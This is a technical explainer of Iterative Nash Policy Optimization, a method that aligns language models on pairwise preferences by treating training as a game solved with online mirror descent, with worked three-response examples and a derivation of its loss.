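# Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO): aligning language models by mirror descent on preference pairs

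## Alignment as a game between two copies of a model

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) is a method for training a language model on pairwise preferences, which are judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Most such methods assume that every response has a hidden numerical score, its reward, and that people tend to pick the response with the higher reward. INPO drops that assumption and treats training as a game between two copies of the model, in which the winner is the copy whose response a judge prefers. The goal is to find a way of responding that no rival can reliably beat.

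Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced INPO in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* in June 2024. Yuheng Zhang, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, did the work during an internship at Tencent AI Lab in Bellevue, with co-authors from both places. ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for an oral presentation. Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already framed language-model alignment as this game in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), first posted in December 2023. They gave an algorithm for a judge whose preference probabilities the trainer already knows. INPO addresses the case where the trainer can only get the judge's verdicts, one pair at a time.

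### Preference training and the Bradley–Terry model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, ask people which response in each pair is better, and use the answers to train a second network, the reward model, that scores any single response. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model.

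Some notation will save words later. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and in this role researchers call it a policy, written π, with π(y) for the probability of response y. (Everything below holds prompt by prompt, so the prompt stays out of the formulas.) The fixed starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. The drift penalty is a multiple τ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

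KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response is under the new policy than under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a log-ratio of 1 nat means a response is about 2.72 times as likely under the new policy. The KL penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

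The reward model in turn rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y has a reward R(y) and that the probability of preferring y to y' is

P(y ≻ y') = σ(R(y) − R(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. This formula rules out cycles. If people usually prefer A to B, then R(A) exceeds R(B); if they usually prefer B to C, then R(B) exceeds R(C); so R(A) exceeds R(C), and people must usually prefer A to C. Because the gaps add, the first two preference rates also determine the third. Most theoretical work in the field assumes that feedback is transitive, whether or not it is, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this as a decisive disadvantage.

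Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, keeps the Bradley–Terry model but removes the separate reward network, and INPO reuses its central device. The policy that maximizes average reward minus τ times the KL divergence has an exact formula:

π_R(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/τ) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy π as τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π_R); it peaks where the KL term vanishes, at π = π_R. The formula looks useless in practice, because Z is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But solve it for the reward and subtract one response from another, and Z drops out:

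R(y) − R(y') = τ log[π_R(y)/π_ref(y)] − τ log[π_R(y')/π_ref(y')]

Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the probability of an observed preference depend only on the policy and the reference policy. Training then adjusts π to make the recorded preferences likely by minimizing −log σ of that difference, where y is the preferred response and y' is the rejected one. This requires no reward model or reinforcement-learning loop, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which is where the σ comes from.

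### Do preferences really form cycles?

INPO replaces the reward with a preference oracle, which is anything that can judge which of two responses is better. The oracle can be a person, a reward model, or a preference model, which is a network that reads both responses together and outputs a probability. P(y ≻ y') is the probability that the oracle picks y over y'. Researchers call these preferences "general" because the only restriction is that swapping the two responses must give a consistent answer, so P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y).

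Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for wanting this extra freedom, some stronger than others. They cite two classic papers on human choice. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory, which also gives every option one position on a scale, cannot represent people's preferences in many economic situations. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, produced cycles in the laboratory. He offered Harvard undergraduates pairs of gambles from a set of five, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected some students to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to go by the odds when they compared the two ends of the set. Of the eighteen students he screened, the eight who showed this pattern came back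 for five weekly sessions and judged every pair 20 times. Six of them chose in cycles, five to a statistically significant degree.

Tversky chose both the gambles and the students to bring out cycles, and he made no claim about how common cycles are. He also listed May's study among earlier experiments that had found no significant violation of transitivity, so the two citations support each other less than they seem to. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) dispute Tversky's own result in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They reanalyzed his data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found most of the data consistent with people who hold a transitive ranking at every moment but change it over time. They imagine an academic who teaches in a different building each day and always meets students at the nearest of three places. Over a term she picks A over B, B over C and C over A,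 each two-thirds of the time, although her ranking on any given day is transitive.

This dispute matters less than it might for preference training, because the Bradley–Terry model describes choice frequencies, and these cycle on either account. Munos and colleagues give the same construction for a population, in which three people rank three responses as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Each person's preferences are consistent, but a randomly chosen person prefers response 1 to 2 with probability 2/3, and likewise 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Any data set that pools many annotators can contain such cycles, though how often they occur with real prompts is an empirical question.

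Zhang and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry reward models agree with human labels only about 70% of the time. This is weak evidence for cycles, because disagreement among annotators limits any model's accuracy. If 70% of annotators favour one response, even a perfect model of the population misses 30% of the labels. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) provides more informative evidence. (Yuheng Zhang and Nan Jiang worked on both this paper and INPO.) It compares a reward model and a preference model, trained from the same base model on the same data, on RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge responses. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base, the preference model scored 94.8% on reasoning and the reward model 87.8%, while their scores on the other three categories were within two points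 of each other. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma base gave the same pattern, with 80.7% against 74.2% on reasoning. The gain is more convincing because the settings had mostly been tuned for the reward model. However, the preference model may have done better because mistakes are easier to spot when both answers are seen side by side. The result is a good reason to use a preference model as the oracle, but it provides little evidence about how often its preferences are cyclical.

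### A game with three responses

The discussion below uses one small example throughout. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the oracle's preferences form a cycle, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table lists how often each response wins against each other response, and against a response drawn from each of two policies.

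| Response | vs A | vs B | vs C | Probability under reference policy | Win rate vs reference policy | Probability under Nash policy | Win rate vs Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

No set of rewards reproduces these numbers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first two preferences imply that A beats C 90% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The cycle is also too strong to come from averaging people who each rank the responses consistently. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the cycle's three preferences, so the averaged probabilities could sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 2.1. Regenwetter and colleagues use this limit as their test of transitivity. The oracle must therefore compare responses pair by pair, as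 a preference model does.

Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward model matches each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the training pairs, but in general not the win rates between individual responses. Fitted to pairs from the reference policy in this example, the model would score A highest, then C, then B. It would predict that A beats C 58% of the time and that C beats B 60% of the time, when in fact C usually beats A and B usually beats C. The scores also depend on which policy generated the responses. If the training pairs came from a policy that answers C 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly, B would score highest.

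Now let two players each choose a policy, and let the oracle compare a response from one with a response from the other. Player 1 wants a high probability of winning, and so does player 2. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player gains by switching, and a Nash policy is one that is a best response to itself. In this game, with no KL penalty, it is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). To check, work out how each response fares against it:

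- A: 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5
- B: 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.5
- C: 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

Against this mixture, every response wins exactly half the time, so every mixture of responses does too, and no opponent can do better. Each response's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C gets the most weight because A beats B by so much, which keeps B, the only response that beats C, rare.

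The guarantee is modest. The Nash policy also wins exactly half the time against the reference policy, whereas always answering A would win 57%. But no opponent can beat the Nash policy more than half the time, including one that always answers C, which beats A 60% of the time. The Nash policy does beat some policies. If there were a fourth response that usually lost to each of the other three, the Nash policy would, on average, beat any policy that sometimes gave that response. Researchers studying sequential choice problems called this solution the von Neumann winner before anyone applied it to language models.

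Munos and colleagues also argue that the mixture is fairer. In one of their examples, three groups of nearly equal size have conflicting preferences over three responses. Reward maximization picks one response and switches to another when the group sizes shift slightly, while the Nash policy gives each response a probability of about a third and changes smoothly. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that the game still averages over people. A response that half the population loves and half detests can have the same expected win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable, and INPO, like the other methods in this family, treats the two alike.

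### The regularized game

For a real model the trainer also wants to stay near the reference policy, for the same reasons as before, so each player pays the KL penalty. Write P(π₁ ≻ π₂) for the probability that a response from π₁ beats one from π₂. The objective of the regularized game is

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τ KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)

Player 1 maximizes J and player 2 minimizes it, so player 2's penalty has a plus sign. In the example, the policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy. At τ = 0.1, the resulting penalty of 0.069 cancels almost all of its gain against the reference policy, so J is 0.501, compared with 0.5 if player 1 keeps the reference policy. The unregularized Nash policy is only 0.225 nats from the reference policy, so its penalty is much smaller.

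Munos and colleagues proved that the game with the KL penalty has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty, there can be more than one. For example, if two responses were interchangeable, a player could split the probability between them in any proportion and do equally well. The KL penalty is strictly curved, so each player has only one best policy against any given opponent. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, combining one player's policy from one equilibrium with the opponent's policy from another also gives an equilibrium. Two different equilibria would therefore give some player two best replies to the same opponent, which the curvature rules out.

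The players share the same policy at equilibrium because the game is symmetric. Swapping them turns J into 1 − J, so if (π₁, π₂) is an equilibrium, (π₂, π₁) is too. Since there is only one equilibrium, π₁ = π₂. Ye and colleagues also proved this, using a similar argument from uniqueness. The trainer can therefore store and update one language model that plays both sides.

The shared policy, π⋆, satisfies J(π⋆, π⋆) = 0.5 and J(π⋆, π) ≥ 0.5 for every other policy π. Because J includes the KL penalties, a policy further from the reference policy than π⋆ can win more than half of the actual comparisons against π⋆ without bringing J(π⋆, π) below 0.5, since its KL penalty is larger. The guarantee becomes a win rate of at least one half only when the penalties are negligible.

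Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap:

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂)

The duality gap of π is the highest score a rival could get against π minus the lowest score π could get against a rival. By symmetry, it equals twice the best rival's score minus 1, and it is zero only at π⋆. The same formula applies when τ = 0, which simplifies the numbers in the example. The strongest rival to the reference policy is "always A", which wins 57% of the time, so the reference policy's gap is 0.14. The strongest rival to "always A" is "always C", which wins 60% of the time, so the gap for "always A" is 0.20. Moving from the reference policy to "always A" would therefore produce a model that wins most comparisons with the old one but is further from equilibrium.

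DPO's closed form says what π⋆ looks like. Hold the opponent fixed at π⋆, and the win rate P(y ≻ π⋆), the probability that response y beats a response drawn from π⋆, plays the role of the reward. The best reply is then proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π⋆)/τ), and because π⋆ is its own best reply,

π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π⋆)/τ)

The unknown policy appears on both sides of the formula, so the formula can't be evaluated directly. Repeatedly switching to the best reply can also fail. Without the penalty, the trainer in the example would go from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, then repeat the cycle. INPO takes smaller steps, using an algorithm called online mirror descent.

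## One step of online mirror descent

Online mirror descent comes from online learning, which studies repeated decisions made before their outcomes are known. In each round, the algorithm chooses a policy, an opponent then assigns a loss to every possible policy, and the algorithm incurs the loss of the one it chose. The opponent can assign any losses, including ones that change every round and depend on everything the algorithm did earlier. This setting suits a model that plays against itself, because its opponent changes whenever the model does.

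### Regret, and why self-play can find an equilibrium

No algorithm can guarantee a small total loss in this setting, since the opponent could make every policy expensive. What it can guarantee is a small regret, which is its total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single policy in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ_t ℓ_t(π_t) − min over π of Σ_t ℓ_t(π)

Here ℓ_t is the loss in round t and π_t is the policy the algorithm chose for that round. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) defines an algorithm as no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

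Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used such an algorithm to solve games. Their player keeps a weight on each option and plays each option in proportion to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with that option's loss. With n options, the player's average loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed mixture by at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T, whatever the opponent does. For three options and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.048. They also proved that if the opponent always picks its most damaging reply, the average of the player's strategies approximately solves the game. Zhang and colleagues cite the later journal paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), as the inspiration for INPO.

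The argument for self-play is simplest without the KL penalty. A policy that plays against itself wins exactly half of the comparisons in every round. By the definition of regret, any fixed rival's average win rate against the same opponents, π_1 to π_T, is therefore at most 1/2 + Regret(T)/T. The rival would have the same win rate against a mixture that picks one of those opponents uniformly at random for each comparison. As Regret(T)/T shrinks, the mixture therefore approaches a Nash policy.

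Zhang and colleagues extend this to the regularized game. Because the KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from the reference policy is no larger than the average divergence of the policies in it. The argument therefore still holds with the penalty, and the duality gap of the mixture is at most 2·Regret(T)/T. This bound applies to the mixture of all the policies in a run, and showing that the last policy also approaches equilibrium requires a separate proof.

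The textbook version of this method uses two no-regret learners, one for each player. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proved that one is enough when the game comes from preferences. If both learners start from the same policy, they face the same losses because P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y), so they make the same update and their policies stay identical in every round. Using a single learner helps in practice because training two networks against each other is notoriously unstable and two large models may not fit in memory.

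### Why the best reply is too big a step

In round t, INPO's loss for a candidate policy π is

ℓ_t(π) = −P(π ≻ π_t) + τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the negative of the candidate's win rate against the current policy, and the second is the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Their sum is, up to a constant, the negative of the candidate's score J(π, π_t) in the regularized game.

A greedy method would minimize this loss outright and use the minimizer as the next policy. The minimizer is the best reply to π_t and, by the same formula as in DPO, is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/τ). Zhang and colleagues reject this method because the next policy may be far from the current one, and they note that its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which adapts the same loss to diffusion models for images, rejects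 it on the same grounds.

In the three-response game, for example, the greedy method without a penalty cycles from A to C to B and back to A. Each new policy beats the last one, but there is no overall progress. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe this as the general weakness of training against one's latest version. Such training relies on the assumption that a policy that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, which is false in games with cycles.

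In each cycle, the greedy player faces A, C and B once each. A policy that always answered A would win (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8)/3, or 56.7%, of comparisons against these opponents, while the greedy player wins 50% because it always faces a copy of itself. Its regret therefore grows by one comparison every 15 rounds, reaching 20 after 300 rounds and 200 after 3,000. Averaging the policies doesn't solve the problem either. The average gives each response a probability of 1/3, and "always A" beats it 56.7% of the time, so its duality gap in the unregularized game is 0.133, compared with 0.14 for the reference policy before any training.

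A strong enough KL penalty can stop the cycling. With τ = 1/6, the greedy method in this game spirals in to (0.597, 0.148, 0.255), the Nash policy of the regularized game for that τ. With τ = 0.08 or less it never settles, and with τ = 0.01 each new policy puts more than 99.9% of its probability on one response, cycling through the responses in the same order as before. Zhang and colleagues set τ to about 0.0017 in their experiments, where a method that is stable only under a heavy penalty would be of little use.

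Taking every past opponent into account, instead of only the latest, does not by itself produce a no-regret algorithm. Orabona considers a player who always picks whatever would have done best over all past rounds. The player chooses a number x between −1 and 1, and the loss is −0.5x in the first round and then alternates between x and −x. After the first round, the player's choice jumps between 1 and −1 and is wrong every time, for a loss of 1 per round. Always choosing 0 would have given a loss of 0. The player overreacts to each new loss, and the remedy is to limit how far one round can move the policy.

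### The update

Online mirror descent does this in two ways. It replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation around the current policy, and it charges a price for moving away from that policy. The slope of the approximation comes from the gradient, which has one entry for each response:

g_t(y) = −P(y ≻ π_t) + τ · (log[π_t(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1)

An entry is low, and the response attractive, if the response often beats the current policy or if the current policy has made it rarer than it was under the reference policy. The +1 comes from differentiating π log π. It is the same for every response, so it has no effect on the result. The next policy is then

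π_{t+1} = the π that minimizes Σ_y π(y) · g_t(y) + η KL(π ‖ π_t)

The weight η sets the penalty for moving away from the current policy, so a larger η means a smaller step, with step size 1/η. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the same update with η as the step size and β in place of τ, and describes INPO as an attempt to track this update in every round.

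The minimization problem has the same form as the one behind DPO, with −g_t(y) in the role of the reward, η in the role of τ, and the current policy in the role of the reference policy. The solution therefore has the same form too:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(−g_t(y)/η)

Now put in the gradient. The win rate contributes exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/η). The logarithm contributes (π_ref(y)/π_t(y))^(τ/η), and its denominator combines with the π_t(y) in front. The result is

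π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η) · π_t(y)^(1−τ/η)

The first factor favors responses that beat the current policy, with a strength that depends on η. At η = 0.5, if one response's win rate is ten percentage points higher than another's, this factor multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e^0.2, or about 1.22. The other two factors form a weighted geometric mean of the reference policy and the current policy, with exponents that add up to 1. The current policy's factor keeps the new policy close to the last one, which provides the stability that the greedy method lacks. The reference policy's factor pulls the model back toward its starting point in every round, which discourages it from exploiting the oracle's mistakes.

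This update reduces to the methods above in two special cases. If τ = 0, the reference policy drops out, leaving π_t(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/η), which is Freund and Schapire's multiplicative weights rule. If τ = η, the current policy drops out, and the update is the greedy best reply. INPO falls between these cases, with η larger than τ.

The straight-line approximation affects only the KL penalty, because the win rate is already linear in π. With the exact penalty, the reference policy would have exponent τ/(η + τ) and the current policy η/(η + τ), and the win rate would be divided by η + τ. The two versions nearly agree when η is much larger than τ.

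Both versions have the same fixed point. If the update leaves a policy π unchanged, then π can replace both π_t and π_{t+1} in the formula, which simplifies to π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ). This is the equation for the Nash policy of the regularized game, and it does not contain η. The choice of η affects the path and whether the process converges, but the fixed point depends only on the oracle, the reference policy and τ.

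### The first round in the three-response game

Take η = 0.5 and τ = 1/6, so that the reference policy has the exponent 1/3 and the current policy 2/3. INPO starts from the reference policy. In the first round π_t and π_ref are therefore the same, their two factors multiply to π_ref(y), and τ has no effect yet. Each response's probability only needs multiplying by exp(P(y ≻ π_ref)/0.5) and then rescaling:

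| Response | Reference probability | Win rate vs reference policy | Multiplier | Product | New probability | Win rate vs new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.57 | 3.127 | 1.563 | 0.568 | 0.552 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.39 | 2.181 | 0.654 | 0.238 | 0.368 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.49 | 2.664 | 0.533 | 0.194 | 0.509 |

The products add up to 2.751, and dividing each product by this sum gives the new probabilities. The sum is also the average multiplier. A becomes more likely because its multiplier is above this average, while B and C become less likely. C's probability falls only slightly because its win rate is almost one half.

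The new policy beats the old one only 51.2% of the time, whereas "always A" would have beaten the old one 57% of the time. But the small step makes the new policy harder to exploit. Its strongest opponent, "always A", beats it 55.2% of the time, so the gap in the unregularized game falls from 0.14 for the old policy to 0.104 for the new one, compared with 0.20 for "always A".

The last column shows why the process can correct itself. C usually beats A, and now that A is more common, C's win rate has risen from just below one half to just above it. In the second round C regains probability, and the policy becomes (0.604, 0.197, 0.199). The reference policy first makes a difference in this round, since without its factor A would have risen to 0.624. Further rounds lead to (0.597, 0.148, 0.255), the same regularized Nash policy that the greedy method finds at this τ. At a much smaller τ, where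 the greedy method cycles, the trainer can still take small steps by choosing a large η.

### Two obstacles to using the update on a language model

With three responses the whole calculation fits in a table. A language model raises two difficulties.

One is the sum of the products, which runs over every possible response, like Z in DPO's formula. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model writes in), there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. The trainer can compute any one response's probability under the current policy and under the reference policy by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. That gives the last two factors of the update, but the response's new probability also depends on the sum.

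The win rate P(y ≻ π_t) is also unknown, because each oracle query returns only a verdict on one pair. This section has so far assumed that the trainer knows the win rates, a setting Zhang and colleagues call "planning".

The trainer could estimate each win rate by sampling. Swamy and colleagues do something similar. They draw several responses from the current policy, compare them with each other, and reward each one by the share of comparisons it wins. But the estimates are noisy, and the update magnifies the noise. For a response that wins about half the time, 100 comparisons leave a typical error of 0.05 in the win rate. The update divides this error by η before exponentiating. At η = 0.5, the response's weight is off by a factor of 1.1, which is harmless. At η = 0.005, the value Zhang and colleagues used in training, the exponent is off by 10, so the weight is off by a factor of about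 22,000.

INPO compares responses in pairs, so the sum cancels as it did in DPO. It also fits the model directly to the oracle's judgments, so it doesn't need the estimates.

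## Turning the step into a loss on preference pairs

DPO's cancellation removes the sum from the mirror-descent update. Handling the unknown win rates takes a second technique, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* for an earlier method called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Together, the two techniques reduce the update to a regression, in which the trainer draws pairs of responses from the current model, asks the oracle which response in each pair is better, and fits a log-ratio to a constant.

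### Cancelling the sum

The logarithm of the update is

log π_{t+1}(y) = P(y ≻ π_t)/η + (τ/η) log π_ref(y) + (1 − τ/η) log π_t(y) − log Z_t

Z_t is the sum of the products, which was 2.751 in the first round of the three-response game. It is the same for every response, so subtracting the corresponding equation for a second response y' removes it. Zhang and colleagues put everything the trainer can compute on one side and define, for any candidate policy π,

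h_t(π, y, y') = log[π(y)/π(y')] − (τ/η) log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] − (1 − τ/η) log[π_t(y)/π_t(y')]

For the target policy, π_{t+1}, this quantity has a known form:

h_t(π_{t+1}, y, y') = (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t))/η

Computing h_t takes the log-probabilities of both responses under the candidate, the reference policy and the current policy, six in total. Only the candidate changes during a round. If h_t were zero for every pair, the candidate would be the weighted geometric mean of the reference and current policies, which is what the update would produce if the oracle had no preferences. So h_t measures how far the candidate has shifted the odds between two responses away from that mean.

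In the first round of the example, the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3, so the odds of A over B are 1.67. Their win rates against the reference policy are 0.57 and 0.39. With η = 0.5, the target for h_t is therefore (0.57 − 0.39)/0.5 = 0.36 nats. This multiplies the odds by e^0.36 ≈ 1.43, raising them to 2.39, which matches the ratio of the new probabilities, 0.568 and 0.238.

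A natural way to train toward the target is to penalize the squared distance from it:

L_t(π) = average over y, y' drawn from π_t of [h_t(π, y, y') − (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t))/η]²

The target policy makes every bracket zero, so it minimizes L_t. Zhang and colleagues prove in their Lemma 5 that no other policy does. If the loss is zero, every pair of responses has the right probability ratio, and these ratios determine the policy because the probabilities must sum to 1. The argument works only if the current policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. This is true in INPO because the update multiplies positive numbers by positive numbers.

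Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved a slightly stronger result for IPO. They describe a policy by its logits, which are unnormalized log-probabilities, one for each response. The loss is a convex quadratic function of the logits, flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every logit. Moving in that direction doesn't change the policy, so the loss has no false minima where training could get stuck. A language model, however, computes all its probabilities from shared weights rather than from a separate logit for each response, and the loss need not be convex in those weights.

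### From win rates to verdicts

L_t still contains the win rates, which the trainer does not know. INPO instead minimizes

average over pairs of [h_t(π, y_w, y_l) − 1/(2η)]²

where y_w is the response the oracle picked and y_l is the one it rejected. The target is now the same constant for every pair, whether the oracle found the choice easy or nearly tossed a coin, and each pair costs one query. Zhang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 6 that this loss equals L_t plus a number that does not depend on π. The two losses therefore have the same minimizer. The equality concerns the population loss, meaning the average over all the pairs the current policy could generate, weighted by how often it generates them.

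The equality fails for individual pairs, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out, and the proof has to use the averaging. It starts from the fact that h_t splits into a term for y minus the same term for y'. Write

u(y) = log π(y) − (τ/η) log π_ref(y) − (1 − τ/η) log π_t(y)

so that h_t(π, y, y') = u(y) − u(y'), and call u(y) the score of y. Multiplying each loss by η and expanding the square gives, for one pair,

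- with win rates: η h_t² − 2 (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)) · (u(y) − u(y')) + constant
- with verdicts: η h_t² − (u(y_w) − u(y_l)) + constant

Swapping two responses only changes the sign of h_t, so the squared terms agree. The middle terms are linear in the scores, so we only need to pick one response y, average over its opponents, and check that u(y) has the same coefficient in both of them.

With verdicts, a comparison contributes +u(y) if y wins and −u(y) if it loses. Since y wins with probability P(y ≻ π_t), the average coefficient of u(y) is 2P(y ≻ π_t) − 1. With win rates, the coefficient is 2P(y ≻ π_t) − 2P(y' ≻ π_t). The opponent y' is a random draw from π_t, and such draws beat π_t half the time on average, so 2P(y' ≻ π_t) averages to 1 and the average coefficient is again 2P(y ≻ π_t) − 1. The result is the same when y is the second response of the pair, which completes the proof.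 For A in the first round, both average coefficients are 2 × 0.57 − 1 = 0.14.

The proof relies on three properties. The log-ratio h_t must split into separate scores for the two responses. The responses must be independent draws, since otherwise the responses compared with y would follow a different distribution from the one that defines its win rate. Both must also come from the same policy, which makes the average win rate one half.

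The factor of 2 in the target comes from using each preference record twice, once in each order. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues set the target to 1/η when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does (in INPO's notation). Averaging the two squared errors gives a single squared error around 1/(2η), plus a constant. Using both orders also makes the estimated loss less noisy.

### Averaging over opponents

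The expanded loss also shows why one constant can replace all the win rates. The linear term weights every comparison equally, raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's by the same amount. The squared term penalizes movement away from the mean of the reference and current policies. A response's score therefore depends on its wins minus its losses, and over many opponents drawn from π_t, its win rate against π_t determines that difference.

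In the example, η = 0.5, so 1/(2η) is 1 and a comparison of A with B has the label +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins. A wins 80% of the time, so the mean label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table gives the mean label and the fitted value of h_t for each pair in the first round.

| Pair | Share of all draws | How often the first response wins | Mean label | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 30% | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.36 |
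| B, C | 12% | 0.7 | +0.4 | −0.20 |
| A, C | 20% | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.16 |

In the remaining 38% of draws both responses are the same, and h_t is zero whatever the policy.

No policy could match all the mean labels, because differences between scores add up to zero around a cycle, while A's margin over B, B's over C and C's over A add up to 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2. Least squares instead gives each response a score equal to the average of its labels over all opponents, weighted by how often each opponent appears. A's score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.14. The same calculation gives −0.22 for B and −0.02 for C. The fitted values in the table are the differences between these scores.

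B beats C 70% of the time, yet the fit moves the odds toward C, from 1.5 to 1 in B's favour before the round to about 1.23 to 1 after it. This happens because half of B's opponents are A, which usually beats B but usually loses to C. Comparisons between B and C make up only 12% of the data, and the votes from B's losses to A outweigh them. Similarly, A gains on C even though C usually beats it.

This is the right answer for the mirror-descent step, which depends only on how each response does against the current policy. After a round, the model will still have moved toward the response that the oracle rejects in some individual pairs. In a game with cycles, such pairs alone do not indicate a fault in the optimization.

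### How a cycle affects training

One round reduces the oracle to a list of scores, which cannot contain a cycle. For example, a second oracle could have transitive preferences, in which A beats B 68% of the time, A beats C 58% of the time and C beats B 60% of the time. Against the reference policy, A, B and C have win rates of 0.57, 0.39 and 0.49, exactly as they do under the cyclic oracle. INPO's first step is therefore identical for both oracles, even though the second oracle prefers A to C and the cyclic one prefers C to A.

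They diverge in the second round because A is now a more common opponent, which raises C's win rate to 0.509 under the cyclic oracle but lowers it to 0.478 under the transitive one. The ranking of the scores can also change over a run. At the regularized Nash policy for τ = 1/6, C has overtaken A, with a win rate of 0.530 to A's 0.519. The pull toward the reference policy, which has more A than C, offsets C's higher win rate.

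INPO therefore handles general preferences by changing the opponent between rounds. The loss accepts labels from any oracle, including one whose preferences are cyclic, but a single round of training cannot respond to the cycle. To do so, the trainer has to draw new pairs from the new policy and query the oracle again.

### Noise in the labels

The loss on verdicts stays above zero even at the target policy, where L_t is zero. In the example, a candidate that has not moved from the reference policy has a loss of 1, because every label is +1 or −1 and every h_t is 0. The perfect step lowers the loss only to 0.951, a fall of less than 5%, so the loss curve is a poor measure of progress. Most of the remaining loss, 0.865, comes from the randomness of the verdicts, since the oracle sometimes picks B over A and the fit cannot predict when. The other 0.086 comes from conflict between the mean labels,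 which no list of scores can fit exactly.

Changing η changes the size of these numbers but not their proportions. At η = 0.005, the value Zhang and colleagues used, the labels are +100 and −100, and the same first round would reduce the loss from 10,000 to 9,512. If the model fitted a label of 100 nats exactly, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's would grow by a factor of about 10^43. Averaging the labels gives a smaller target, but a ten-point difference in win rate still corresponds to 20 nats, or a factor of nearly 500 million.

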